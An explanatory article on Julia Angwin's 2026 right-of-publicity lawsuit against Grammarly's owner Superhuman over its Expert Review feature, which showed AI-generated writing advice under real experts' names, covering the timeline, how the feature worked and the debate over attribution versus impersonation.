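# Julia Angwin's lawsuit against Grammarly's owner over the AI "Expert Review" feature

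## The lawsuit, the two sides and the sequence of events

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the use of real people's names to present AI-generated writing advice. Julia Angwin, an American investigative journalist, filed it on 11 March 2026 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The defendant, Superhuman Platform, Inc. (Superhuman), owns Grammarly, a widely used program that corrects and rewrites text.

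In August 2025 Grammarly gave its paying customers a feature called Expert Review. It used a large language model to generate suggestions on a user's draft, and displayed them beside the names of authors, journalists and scholars whose work had supposedly inspired them. The names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Angwin, who says the company never asked her. Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, disabled the feature on the day she sued. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised but maintains that her legal claims have no merit.

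### The plaintiff and the company

A civil case in an American federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) gives her account of what happened, names the laws she thinks the defendant broke and says what she wants the court to order. Everything in the complaint is an allegation until the defendant admits it or the plaintiff proves it.

Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) is 18 pages long and opens with her career. She has reported on privacy, technology and business for 25 years. She worked at *The Wall Street Journal* from 2000 to 2013, where she was on a team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2003, and then at ProPublica, an independent news organisation, until 2018. That year she founded The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates the effects of technology on society, and in 2024 she founded Proof News, a nonprofit journalism studio. She is now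 a contributing Opinion editor at *The New York Times*. One of her two books, *Dragnet Nation* (2014), is about surveillance. Her career matters to the case because she accuses Superhuman of exploiting the reputation she built in it.

Superhuman was formerly called Grammarly. Grammarly launched in 2009, according to Casey Newton's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, an article of 9 March 2026 in the technology newsletter Platformer. In December 2024 the company bought Coda, a collaboration platform, and Coda's chief executive, Mehrotra, became chief executive of Grammarly as part of the deal. In June 2025 it bought an AI email program, Superhuman Mail. In October 2025 it took that product's name for the whole company and kept Grammarly as a brand, according to *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* (2026) by Stevie Bonifield, a reporter at the technology site The Verge. Expert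 Review came out two months before the name change, and much of the press coverage calls the defendant "Grammarly".

Angwin cites the company's own claims of 40 million daily users and $700 million in annual revenue, and says that it raised $1 billion in financing in 2025. Tens of millions of people use the free version. The paid version, which included Expert Review, costs $12 a month. These figures are for Grammarly as a whole and don't show how much Expert Review earned. Angwin alleges that Superhuman earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included the feature, but only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet document. Mehrotra says that the feature was used very little.

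### What Angwin claims

Three of Angwin's four claims rest on the right of publicity, which is a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. Most of the better-known disputes between writers and AI companies concern copyright instead. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that a copyright claim depends on whether the company copied someone's creative work, while a publicity claim depends on whether it used someone's identity. Angwin therefore does not have to show that Grammarly reproduced any of her sentences. She accuses the company of analysing her published work to produce advice in her name, but the complaint contains no copyright claim.

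The right of publicity comes from state law in the United States, and its scope differs from one state to the next. Angwin counts at least 25 states with statutes similar to New York's, in an essay for *The New York Times* that Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, a post on a linguistics blog, quotes at length. In the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, a statement supporting the suit, the writers' organisation repeats its long-standing call for a federal law, so that an author's remedies would no longer depend on where the author lives. Angwin relies on the law of two states: New York, where she lives and works, and California, where Superhuman has its headquarters. Her claims, each of them on behalf of herself and the other people named, are these:

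1. Under California's common law, the body of law that judges have built up through their decisions, Superhuman appropriated their identities for its own advantage without consent and injured them by doing so.
2. Under Section 3344 of California's Civil Code, Superhuman knowingly used their names to sell a product without their prior consent.
3. Under Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, Superhuman used their names within the state for advertising or trade without their written consent.
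4. As an alternative to the first three claims, Superhuman must give up what it earned from the names, because keeping the money would be unjust enrichment, meaning a benefit gained unfairly at the plaintiff's expense.

Angwin asks the court to declare that Superhuman broke the law, forbid further violations, and award damages and lawyers' fees. She also requests a jury trial.

A federal court can hear claims under state law when the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. For a class action of this kind, the threshold is $5 million. Angwin asserts that the amount in dispute exceeds this threshold, as she must to get into federal court this way, but she does not name the sum she wants. Miles Klee made the same point in a report for *Wired*, which FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026) quotes. The threshold explains why the $5 million figure appears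 in much of the coverage. The Human2AI, a website that summarised the affair, wrongly presents it as the minimum that Angwin is seeking.

In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same grievance, and the result can bind the whole group. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman used for Expert Review without their consent, a group she says numbers at least in the hundreds. She also proposes a subclass of New York State residents. The proposed class has no legal standing as a class until a judge certifies it, after deciding, among other things, that the members are numerous enough and their claims similar enough to justify a single case. Angwin was the only named plaintiff when she filed, so the plural in the Authors Guild's title is premature. Her complaint cites King and Tyson as examples of people whose names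 Grammarly used.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Grammarly launched Expert Review quietly, and it went largely unnoticed for about half a year. On 4 March 2026, *Wired* reported that the feature was giving feedback under the names of dead professors. Two days later, The Verge published an article by Bonifield, who had fed drafts of Verge stories into the feature and received suggestions under the names of colleagues, including editor-in-chief Nilay Patel. The Verge also found the names of more than a dozen technology journalists from other publications in the feature, including Newton's.

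The Verge asked Superhuman whether it had considered notifying these people. Alex Gay, a vice-president for marketing, replied that they appeared because their published works "are publicly available and widely cited", but did not claim that the company had their permission.

Newton learned from Bonifield's article that his name was in the product. He signed up for a free trial and tested it on a colleague's draft and one of his own. He never managed to get advice under his own name, but he did get it under others, including those of Kara Swisher, a technology journalist and a friend of his; Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of how companies develop AI; and Julia Angwin. When he sent Swisher a screenshot, she called the company's executives "rapacious information and identity thieves". Newton's article came out on Monday 9 March. Angwin says she learned from it that her name was being used,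 and that Superhuman had never told her.

By then the company had made a limited concession. It declined Newton's request to interview Mehrotra but told him that experts could opt out by emailing a dedicated address to have their names removed. Bonifield says the inbox opened on 10 March, so the company seems to have told Newton about the offer a day before it took effect. In a statement to Newton, the company said it wanted the people concerned to have "greater control over whether their name is used".

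A commenter at Language Log pointed out that people had no way to check whether Grammarly was using their names, which weakened the offer in practice. Users could not pick a particular reviewer, as Newton had found. Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at *The Atlantic* whose name The Verge had seen in the feature, pasted in many of her own articles and then imitations written by a chatbot, but the reviewer bearing her name never appeared. The right to object was of little use to an academic who did not subscribe to Grammarly or follow technology news. Some of the people named could not object at all, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996.

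On Wednesday 11 March, about seven months after the launch, Superhuman dropped the opt-out and disabled Expert Review. Ailian Gan, the company's director of product management, told The Verge that it had "clearly missed the mark" and was sorry. Mehrotra published a longer apology on LinkedIn, which *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* (Bonifield, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that the company had received "valid critical feedback" from experts who worried that the feature "misrepresented their voices". He said the company had fallen short and would rethink its approach.

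Mehrotra describes the fault more narrowly than Angwin does. He apologised in response to a concern about misrepresentation, meaning that the suggestions did not sound like the people named beside them. Angwin makes that complaint too, but her legal claims begin with the lack of permission and would remain even if she might have made every suggestion herself.

His promise for the future addressed her objection more directly. Superhuman would redesign the feature so that experts could choose whether to take part, have real control over how it represented them, and set their own business terms. Within about two days, the company had moved from letting people opt out to saying it would include only those who opted in.

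Angwin filed her complaint the same day. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) quotes Mehrotra as saying that Superhuman announced the withdrawal before she filed. Headlines such as The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* imply the reverse. Other evidence is consistent with Mehrotra's account. Klee reported that Angwin filed in the afternoon, and Times Higher Education reported that the announcement came earlier that day. The complaint alleges that Superhuman "continues to use" the names, which suggests that Angwin's lawyers wrote that passage before they knew of the shutdown. The order probably matters more to the company's reputation than to the case, since Angwin is suing over the months when the feature was running.

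A few accounts give the wrong filing date for the lawsuit. The Human2AI says that Angwin filed on 9 March, which may be a confusion with the date of Newton's article. Her lawyer dated the complaint 11 March, and the court's stamp on every page shows the same date. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026), published on Thursday 12 March, also reports that she filed on Wednesday.

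### After the filing

Mehrotra has since said in a statement to Times Higher Education that Superhuman was sorry, but that it had reviewed the lawsuit, believed the claims to be "without merit" and would "strongly defend against them". The apology should not be read as an admission of liability, because a company can regret a product that angered the people it depended on and still hold that the law allowed it.

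Angwin explained her reasons for suing in a *New York Times* essay on 13 March, which Language Log quotes. She wrote that she would normally end a story about AI and exploitation by calling for new laws, but that an old law would be enough in this case. She called what Grammarly had sold "a deepfake of my mind", using the term for a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person.

Mehrotra then kept a scheduled interview with The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, which released the episode on 23 March, titled *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (2026). The host, Patel, was one of the people whose names Expert Review had used. Mehrotra called Expert Review a "bad feature" and a "buried" one, but he defended its use of names as a form of attribution, which Patel flatly rejected. Mehrotra also suggested that something like Expert Review could have a future, with creators training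 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) to represent them to their audiences.

Superhuman has said more than once that it intends to bring the idea back. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education in March that the company was already working on a version that would offer more to both users and experts. Expert Review was still unavailable when Bonifield wrote the chronology of the affair, after the *Decoder* interview. On 22 October 2026, the menu of AI agents on Grammarly's home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, contained four items: a résumé builder, a citation finder, an AI grader and a tool called Reader Reactions. A home page menu is not a complete list of a company's products, so Expert Review's absence from it is fair evidence that Superhuman had not relaunched the feature prominently, but weaker evidence that it had released no successor.

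The case, number 1:26-cv-02005, is assigned to Judge John G. Koeltl. As of 8 June 2026, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the case page on the legal news service Law360, listed one article, an 11 March report on the complaint. The page lists news stories rather than court filings, so Superhuman may have answered the complaint or asked the judge to dismiss it by then without Law360 reporting it.

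## How Expert Review attached real names to AI advice

Expert Review was one of about a dozen AI tools in Grammarly's document editor. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes the editor as having a space for text and a sidebar for the tools, which also included a proofreader, a paraphraser and a plagiarism checker. When a user wrote or pasted in a draft and clicked a button, Grammarly placed comments beside particular passages under the names of real people.

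When Grammarly announced Expert Review in a press release of 18 August 2025, it did not mention the people whose names the feature used. It introduced the feature as one of eight AI agents and described it as a source of "personalized, topic-specific feedback" that would help writing meet academic or professional standards. Its example was a marketing director checking a product announcement against current industry practice.

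Grammarly's product page, *Expert Review*, promised "Feedback inspired by real experts" and compared the experience to "having trusted expert reviewers by your side". It said the feedback drew on "publicly available expert content", but did not explain what that content was or how the tool used it. The company has since removed a help page that, Bonifield reports, had screenshots of the feature with the names of Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Carl Sagan. Whatever the software did on its own, someone at the company had seen those three names and thought them suitable for publication.

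The copy of the announcement on the company's website no longer mentions the tool. It still refers to eight agents but lists only seven (Grammarly, 2025). It also uses "high-quality" where the press release had "expert assistance" and "expert-level feedback". The company does not date these changes, so it is unclear whether they were a response to the lawsuit.

It is also unclear who could use Expert Review at first. According to the press release, the agents were rolling out to free and paying users, and only the AI detector and the plagiarism checker required a paid plan. Angwin describes Expert Review as a tool for paying customers, which is consistent with how Newton reached it in March 2026, through a free trial of the paid product. Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture, reached it the same way and published screenshots of her trials in *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews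 by real scholars* (2026). Either Grammarly put the tool behind a paywall at some point or free users had it too. The answer affects how many people saw the names and how much the names could have helped sell subscriptions.

### From the draft to the inserted sentence

Angwin's complaint gives the fullest description of what a user saw and includes screenshots of comments under her name. After the user clicked the button, Grammarly displayed the messages "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". In Angwin's example, it then displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short biography that described her as an investigative journalist, a Pulitzer Prize finalist, a former editor-in-chief of The Markup and an author of works on digital privacy.

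The biography was recognisably Angwin's. It mentioned that she led two teams that were Pulitzer finalists, but not that she belonged to one that won. The Verge found that some other people's descriptions had outdated job titles. Bonifield pointed out that the company could have avoided this mistake by asking them.

Next, brief comments appeared beside particular passages, each with the expert's name. Angwin quotes six, none longer than seven words. "Sharpen the opening" would suit almost any article, but others, such as "Simplify technical tracker description" and "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront", fitted the draft more closely. The draft was evidently about online tracking and relied on data from volunteers, much like Angwin's own work. She does not say who submitted it.

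Clicking on a comment opened a more detailed suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the named expert. In several of the published tests, this description also named a particular book or podcast. The user could then click a button, labelled "Show example" in Rettberg's screenshots, to see an example of the recommended change, and click again to insert it into the draft.

In her *New York Times* essay, which Language Log quotes, Angwin gave what appears to be an example of such text. It was a sentence about whether Meta, Facebook's owner, could be "quietly leveraging this intimate information to refine ad targeting" or using it for its business in other, unseen ways. Angwin had not written the sentence, but she concluded that Grammarly apparently thought she would suggest it.

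By this last step the tool was writing part of the draft as well as commenting on it. Rettberg thought most people would find it hard to use the feature without simply accepting its suggestions. A user who accepted one would have a sentence written by a language model, and recommended under the name of a journalist who knew nothing about it, in a document the user would presumably present as their own.

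### The labels around the names

Grammarly put a check mark beside the experts' names. On social networks, a check mark has often meant the platform has confirmed someone's identity, and Patel told Mehrotra that the mark made the names look "somehow official". Bonifield wrote after the shutdown that the icon's purpose was still unclear.

The company also used the word "Verified" in its online store. The tool's entry there, Superhuman's *Expert Review*, had that label in early March 2026, and the company explained that people had reviewed verified agents "for quality and support", so the label applied to the software. Nothing shows that the check marks in the editor meant the same thing, and a customer who saw one beside a person's name had little reason to think so.

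Suggestions also came with links to sources. The company said in a statement to Newton that it had designed the tool to help users "discover influential perspectives and scholarship", but The Verge's reporters found that the links were often broken or led to unrelated articles. According to The Decoder, a technology news site unrelated to The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, The Verge also found that some links led to spam sites.

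Other links opened copies of The Verge's own paywalled stories on web archiving sites. These articles were genuine but contained no editing advice. A user who followed such a link could confirm that the named expert existed and had published something, but not that the expert had ever recommended anything like the suggestion on the screen.

Grammarly's disclaimer described references to experts as "for informational purposes only" and added that they "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals or entities". Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page. Wired quoted almost identical wording that referred to "this product", and Bonifield saw a "subtle" version in the tool's side panel.

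In *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Mehrotra said that there was a disclosure next to every link, at the top and bottom of the panel, and that it clearly ruled out any relationship with the experts. Newton had a screenshot of a comment with Kara Swisher's name in blue beside the draft and no indication there that Grammarly had generated it. These accounts could both be accurate if the notices were in the panel and the name was next to the text, in which case the two men would disagree mainly about where a user was likely to look.

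The disclaimer denied affiliation and endorsement, but it did not state that a language model had written the comments or that the experts had never seen the draft. Users had to infer this from the word "inspired" and from Grammarly's general description of the tool as an AI agent. Most users probably realised that Stephen King was not reading their work, but the arrangement was harder to guess when the expert was a less famous academic or editor whom a software company might plausibly have hired.

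Angwin also alleges, "upon information and belief", that Grammarly structured the feature so that customers would believe the experts were giving the feedback themselves, or at least had some association with it. Screenshots alone cannot prove what the company intended. The phrase "finding experts to review your piece" supports her inference, while the word "inspired" and the disclaimer count against it.

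Mehrotra has offered a more innocent explanation. He said a small team, probably a product manager and a couple of engineers, saw that people were already asking chatbots what a writer they admired would think of their work, and tried to meet that demand. He also said he had spent no time on the feature before the complaints arrived. Internal documents might show whether the team discussed how users would understand the names, but none are public.

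### What the testers submitted and what came back

Several journalists and academics tried Expert Review before the company withdrew it. Each tested a few drafts of their own choosing and published the results that struck them, so their reports show what the feature could produce, but not how often it did so.

Newton began with a first draft by his colleague Ella Markianos about a protest at OpenAI. The experts Grammarly offered included Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", and Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation. A comment near the top of the draft appeared under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. It recommended starting with sensory imagery, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". An explanation underneath cited how *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou's book about Theranos, uses vivid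 detail to draw readers in.

Newton didn't object to the advice itself, which he called anodyne, but he wondered why anyone would need Carreyrou's name to deliver it. He answered that plenty of people would love to write like Carreyrou, while nobody is trying to write like Grammarly.

Further down, a comment under Swisher's name suggested that Markianos add a narrative digression, and Grammarly said Swisher's podcast had inspired the comment. Newton could judge it better than most because the real Swisher often gives him suggestions. He describes hers as blunt, clear-eyed and very funny, and says the proposed digression was of "dubious value".

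Newton had also edited the draft himself, which gives a rough idea of what the feature was imitating. He looked for ways to tighten the opening and cut some of the exposition, and he wondered whether the protest could lead into a larger story about the backlash against AI. He and Markianos then passed the draft back and forth several times. Expert Review commented on passages separately, and Newton felt this was hardly a review at all.

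Gebru's and Angwin's names came up in his second test, on a draft of his own. He could narrow the suggestions by clicking on topics that Grammarly had generated from the text. When he clicked on one of these, Grammarly offered him experts in "media ethics".

Nieman Lab, which reports on the future of journalism, ran an early draft of its story about Expert Review through the tool. According to Nieman Lab's *A lot of journalism folks are offering editing advice*, a comment in the style of Pamela Samuelson, a legal scholar and copyright expert, mentioned that the people in the feature had not given permission to use their names. This is probably the closest match between an expert and a comment's subject in the published results. But the draft was about that problem, so a language model could have produced the comment without any information about Samuelson's scholarship or Grammarly's dealings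 with the experts.

*Grammarly AI expert review controversy* (2026), a secondhand summary on The Human2AI, names the tester as Laura Hazard Owen and says that she also received suggestions under the names of the newspaper editor Marty Baron and the media critic Margaret Sullivan. The website gives the wrong date for the lawsuit, so this account may be unreliable.

When The Verge tested the feature on its own drafts, the names of Patel and three colleagues, David Pierce, Tom Warren and Sean Hollister, came up. Patel read the advice attributed to him aloud to Mehrotra in the *Decoder* interview. The draft was apparently about a smartwatch, and the comment recommended a headline with "emotional or stakes-based words that could underscore why this launch matters right now". Grammarly cited *The Vergecast*, a podcast Patel co-hosts, as the inspiration. Patel said he had been an editor for more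 than 15 years and had never said anything like that, on the podcast or elsewhere.

Kishonna Gray, who studies race and video games, was visiting Rettberg, who wanted to show her how the feature worked. They asked Grammarly to generate a 1,000-word essay on Black game studies and then sent it to Expert Review, which returned a comment under Gray's name. The comment was a suggestion to be more precise about time, and the sample revision added the words "In the early 2000s". Grammarly justified the change by noting that Gray's scholarship is situated, meaning that it connects the experiences of Black players to what is happening around them.

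Rettberg thought the advice "isn't bad" but had little to do with the reason given for it. Adding a rough date to a sentence does not make it situated in Gray's sense. For a second machine-written text, about electronic literature, Expert Review named a different group of scholars and gave similarly bland suggestions.

### How Grammarly chose the names

Patel asked Mehrotra whether the feature worked from a fixed list of names, picked them at random or hallucinated them. Mehrotra replied that they "came right from the popular LLMs" (large language models). He compared the process to giving a chatbot a piece of writing, asking it who the most useful reviewers would be, and telling it to base its feedback on those people's most interesting works. He mentioned Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as examples of chatbots that could do this, but did not identify the model behind Expert Review. Superhuman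 uses other companies' models.

Two weeks earlier, Newton had written that Grammarly had "curated a list of real people" and let its models make up advice on their behalf. If Mehrotra is right, there was no such list, and the model proposed names separately for each draft.

The tests fit Mehrotra's version better, because the names matched the subject of the text so closely, down to specialists in electronic literature, but they don't rule out a long list sorted by topic. Rettberg could not get the tool to produce her own name. Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic* had the same trouble, and got other technology journalists, academics who study popular culture and famous writers of narrative nonfiction. Her boss had two chatbots write essays designed to bring up her name, but that failed too. The software evidently tended to produce certain names for any given draft, and writing about a subject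 for a living did not guarantee being one of them.

Grammarly told customers on its product page that they could "Choose the experts and publications" behind the suggestions. Newton found only the topic tags. The company may have removed a control that existed at launch, or it may have counted the tags as a choice.

If a model supplied the names for each draft, as Mehrotra described, the company may not have known in advance whose names it would display. It could only have honoured an opt-out by checking the model's answers against a list of people who had objected. It could, however, find out afterwards which names had appeared. Mehrotra said that Superhuman had logged all the interactions, without tagging them by name, and that he expected to have to produce the records for the lawsuit. He would not tell Patel how often Patel's name had appeared, but said the number was "very small" for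 nearly everyone.

Patel wondered whether the company might argue that it had never used Angwin's name until she went looking for it. Mehrotra said this would not be the core of the defence. The argument would be difficult anyway, because Newton had seen her name before she knew about the feature, when he tested a draft that he had not written to make it appear. But Newton was a journalist investigating the product, and only the logs can show how many ordinary customers saw her name.

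### Whether the tool consulted anyone's work

Angwin states as fact, not "upon information and belief", that Grammarly based the advice on her published work, but she offers no direct evidence of how the software worked. Mehrotra's description is similar in that he told Patel each suggestion came from "a specific work from a specific person".

A language model can comment on a book without consulting it. For a well-known author, its training data will usually include reviews, interviews and summaries, and perhaps some of the author's own writing. Given a draft about a protest and the name John Carreyrou, a model can recommend vivid scenes and name *Bad Blood*, because people have often praised the book's scene-setting.

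Developers can also build a tool that searches for an author's work, copies passages from it into the model's instructions and asks for advice based on them. Or they can have the model write the advice first and then find a suitable name for it. The user might see much the same screen in every case. The messages about finding experts and applying their ideas imply that the tool works in that order, but a company can display those messages whatever the software is doing.

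The source links are the best available clue, but they are ambiguous. A model working from memory would be unlikely to produce the exact address of an archived news story, so the links to copies of Verge articles suggest that the tool had access to a search engine or a stored collection of pages. The broken and irrelevant links could come from invented references or a bad search. Even a correct link does not prove that the model used the page to write the comment, since the software could have looked for a plausible source afterward.

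Public evidence does not establish which method produced the comments under Angwin's name. The instructions Grammarly sent to the model, and any material attached to them, would help answer this. Her lawyers can request these records if the case reaches discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Angwin's main claims concern the use of her name, so they don't depend on whether the model drew on her writing. That question matters more to Mehrotra's defence of the feature. A suggestion based on passages from *Dragnet Nation* would have some connection to the book, even if Angwin disagreed with the suggestion. If the model used only her name and reputation, it is harder to see how the linked source supported the suggestion.

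### Whether the advice was any good

Mehrotra has conceded that the feature served neither users nor experts well. He agrees with Patel that this was because published work has already been edited and shows little of how its author would edit someone else. He thinks AI cannot reliably infer how someone edits from their published work, so a good version of the feature would need the experts themselves to explain how they edit.

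The published examples support him. Grammarly took a quality of someone's finished work and turned it into an instruction. Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* is full of vivid scenes, so the tip under his name was sensible but predictable. For Gray, Grammarly reduced an approach to scholarship to a phrase about the date. It cited a podcast for Patel's advice, but he says he had never said anything like it there. A user could still have found any of these comments useful, as generic writing advice often is, but the expert's name added only authority.

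Grammarly quoted two customers on the product page. One, a legal assistant who had used the tool on a research proposal, said the suggestions were "just like advice I'd gotten from a mentor". Companies choose their own testimonials, so this is weak evidence of the tool's quality, but it shows what kind of help Grammarly wanted people to expect.

In her essay, Angwin called the sentence about Meta "clunky" and its point "weirdly unspecific", and she was plainly annoyed that anyone might think she wrote it. Yet her lawyers wrote on the first page of the complaint that users "got helpful feedback from acclaimed writers". They cannot have meant this literally, since the whole case rests on the writers having given no feedback. They seem to be describing the product as Grammarly marketed it, before they turn to the "one big problem", the lack of permission.

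The word "helpful" is still an odd choice, because later in the complaint Angwin objects that she might disagree with the advice entirely. But if the feedback was helpful, she can more easily argue that her name was part of a product worth paying for, and if it was poor, she has more reason to complain that customers associated it with her.

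## Whether the feature credited people or impersonated them

Both sides use the verb "attribute", but with different meanings. Mehrotra means that Grammarly named its sources, as a footnote does. Angwin means something closer to forgery. In her complaint, she says she wants to stop the company from "attributing words to" the named experts "that they never uttered".

Attribution here means naming the source of something a person said or wrote. Impersonation means presenting words as coming from someone who did not produce them. The claim that a person inspired a new piece of advice falls between the two. Whoever makes that claim takes responsibility for the advice and credits the person only with an influence. The claim is true if the person's work shaped the advice, and false if someone wrote the advice first and found a suitable name afterwards.

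Grammarly officially claimed only that the experts had "inspired" Expert Review's suggestions. Mehrotra argues that this was proper credit, while his critics think it was impersonation with a disclaimer.

### Mehrotra's defence

Patel's first question on the subject was about money. *Sloppelgängers*, a Present Age newsletter article about the interview, says he asked three times how much Superhuman should pay to use his name. The first two times, Mehrotra talked about attribution. The third time, he said that experts who built their own agents for the company's store should get paid and that the store already had a 70/30 revenue split, but he never said how much Superhuman should pay for the names in Expert Review.

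His defence starts from the fact that the experts' work was public. In *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, he says that people who put their work on the internet, himself included, "hope people use it". That is true of most writers, and anyone may read *Bad Blood* and learn from it, but neither point settles whether a company may put Carreyrou's name on a comment about a stranger's draft.

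Mehrotra then argued that people who use someone's work should say whose it is, and that "to attribute you, you have to use your name". He called this "a human contract" that the internet depends on, and pointed out that many products use writers' work without crediting them. He has a point if Grammarly did draw on a particular book for a suggestion, since naming the book is more honest than hiding it.

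He also relies on the wording, saying that every mention made clear that a person and a specific work had inspired the suggestion, and included a link. J.W. Brewer, a commenter at Language Log, agreed that "inspired by" is a conventional way to signal that someone did not authorise a product and will get no royalties from it, but acknowledged that the public may not know the convention. Another commenter objected that Grammarly had gone further by putting particular authors' names on particular pieces of advice.

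Finally, the feature may have benefited the experts. The company told Newton it wanted to provide "new ways for influential voices to reach new audiences". Mehrotra said the authors and YouTubers he had consulted wanted a lasting connection with their audiences, and that one creator who sells books had lost half of their traffic from Google in a year. A prominent name and a working link might bring such a person some readers. But Mehrotra said hardly anyone used Expert Review, so it can't have brought the experts many readers, and the links often failed. Writers who wanted the exposure could have agreed to it if the company had asked.

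Patel rejected the idea that this was attribution. "You just made something up and put my name on it," he said. He had never given the headline advice that Grammarly credited to *The Vergecast*, so there was no original statement to attribute. He added that invented advice didn't benefit him and might make his real work less useful to people.

Mehrotra's best answer compared the software to a person. He said that someone who reads a writer's work and tells an audience "this is what I think they meant" might be wrong, but would not be impersonating anyone. He had earlier given the example of someone making a video about what they think Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer on YouTube, would say. Patel agreed that people do this, but said of doing it himself, "That idea is clearly mine."

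The comparison does answer the strictest form of Patel's objection. Critics and biographers often speculate about what a writer would have thought of a subject, with no original statement on it to cite, and nobody accuses them of impersonation. But their audience knows who is speculating and can ask for reasons or blame them for a bad guess.

Expert Review made this much less clear by putting the expert's name on the short comment and the word "inspired" only in the longer explanation. If the comment had appeared under Grammarly's name and cited *Bad Blood* as an influence, Mehrotra's comparison would have been much closer.

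He also warned that treating every reference to a person as a use of their name and likeness "would break the internet". He said Patel had talked about him on a show the week before without needing his permission. Patel replied that *Decoder* had made him sign a release before appearing, because the show's lawyers would not let it use his face without one.

Neither example is much like Expert Review. Patel's listeners wanted to hear about Mehrotra, who was the subject of the discussion. Grammarly's customers wanted help with their own writing, not information about John Carreyrou, whose name gave them a reason to accept that help.

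### Five uses of Stephen King's name

Stephen King makes a good test case because he has published a book of writing advice, *On Writing* (2000). Suppose that someone has written a horror story full of adverbs. There are several ways in which King's name could end up next to it:

| Use of the name | Who selects it | Whether a source exists | What the user believes | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
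| A writing program quotes King exactly and links to his book | The program's maker | Yes, a sentence in the book | King wrote the sentence, which is true | The maker, and King if the link sells a copy |
| The program accurately summarises his advice | The program's maker | Yes, but the wording is new | King holds this view, which is true | The same people |
| A humorist publishes a labelled parody of King editing the story | The humorist | Only the manner it mocks | The humorist wrote it | The humorist |
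| A user asks a chatbot to edit the story as King would | The user | His books may have influenced the model, but he never gave this advice | A machine is imitating King | The chatbot's maker, if the user pays |
| Expert Review chooses King and comments under his name | Grammarly's software | At best a related work, but he never gave this advice | Unclear, and probably different for different users | Superhuman |

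The quotation is the simplest example of attribution. King wrote that "the road to hell is paved with adverbs", and a user can look it up. Nobody would think he had read the user's story. But a company is still displaying his name in a product it sells, without asking him. Angwin's legal claims depend on consent and commercial purpose, so calling the use of someone's name attribution doesn't settle them.

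A summary requires more trust because the user depends on the program to summarize the writer correctly. The program's summary might be that King recommends cutting adverbs and making the second draft about ten per cent shorter than the first, and he does recommend both in *On Writing*. If the output then includes a claim that King would delete a particular adverb, the program has applied his rule to a sentence he never saw, which is a small and probably safe inference.

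At Language Log, Brewer suggested a similar product that would edit text using the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*. He thought a company should be able to sell it without paying their heirs, if it was careful about how it referred to the two men. Expert Review would have been easier to defend if it had worked this way. But Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* is an account of a corporate fraud, so Grammarly had to infer his supposed editing advice from the way he told the story.

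Suppose a magazine runs a parody in which "Stephen King" edits a shopping list as if it were a horror story. The comments are also invented, but readers know that King didn't write them. Inventing someone's words is therefore not enough to make something an impersonation. It also matters whether the audience can tell who is speaking.

A user who asks a chatbot to imitate King supplies the name and knows that a machine will answer. The user is therefore unlikely to be deceived, even if the result sounds nothing like him. The chatbot company may earn a subscription fee without having to offer King as a reviewer.

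Mehrotra said that Expert Review gave people "exactly the same experience" as a chatbot. In his example, though, the user asks the chatbot to recommend reviewers. A Grammarly user clicked a button for feedback, and the software attached King's name to the feedback. The user had not asked for an imitation and had to work out from the labels that this was one. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026), a law firm's blog post about the case, says the commercial difference is that a person's identity becomes "part of what is being sold".

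Judging by the screenshots, the short comments came close to impersonation because the expert was the only apparent speaker. The longer explanations were closer to presenting the expert as an inspiration for the advice. A user who read only the comments could reasonably have formed a different impression from one who opened every explanation and read the disclaimer.

### How different other AI products are

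Newton had already raised the chatbot comparison against his own complaint. He pointed out that anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and ask it to "edit this the way Casey Newton would", and that it will do so without asking his permission, paying him or even showing a disclaimer. He still thought Expert Review was worse, but said "the distinction is narrower than I'd like it to be".

He saw a difference because Grammarly had deliberately turned something every large language model can do into a feature and charged for it. This argument holds even if the model chose the names, as Mehrotra says, because somebody still decided to build a tool that would always display real people's names.

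Newton was more worried about the uses of his work that he can't see. Most of his published writing appears to be in the models already, influencing their answers in ways he never agreed to. "Grammarly just had the bad manners to put my name on it," he wrote. Mehrotra also said that other products use people's work without attribution, but he counted the naming in Grammarly's favour.

This gives companies an awkward incentive to leave out writers' names, since Newton can't sue over the use of his name if a company draws on his work without mentioning him. If Angwin wins, some companies may start asking writers for permission, but others could keep the advice and delete the names. Removing Carreyrou's name would not have changed how useful the suggestion about chalk dust and echoing chants was.

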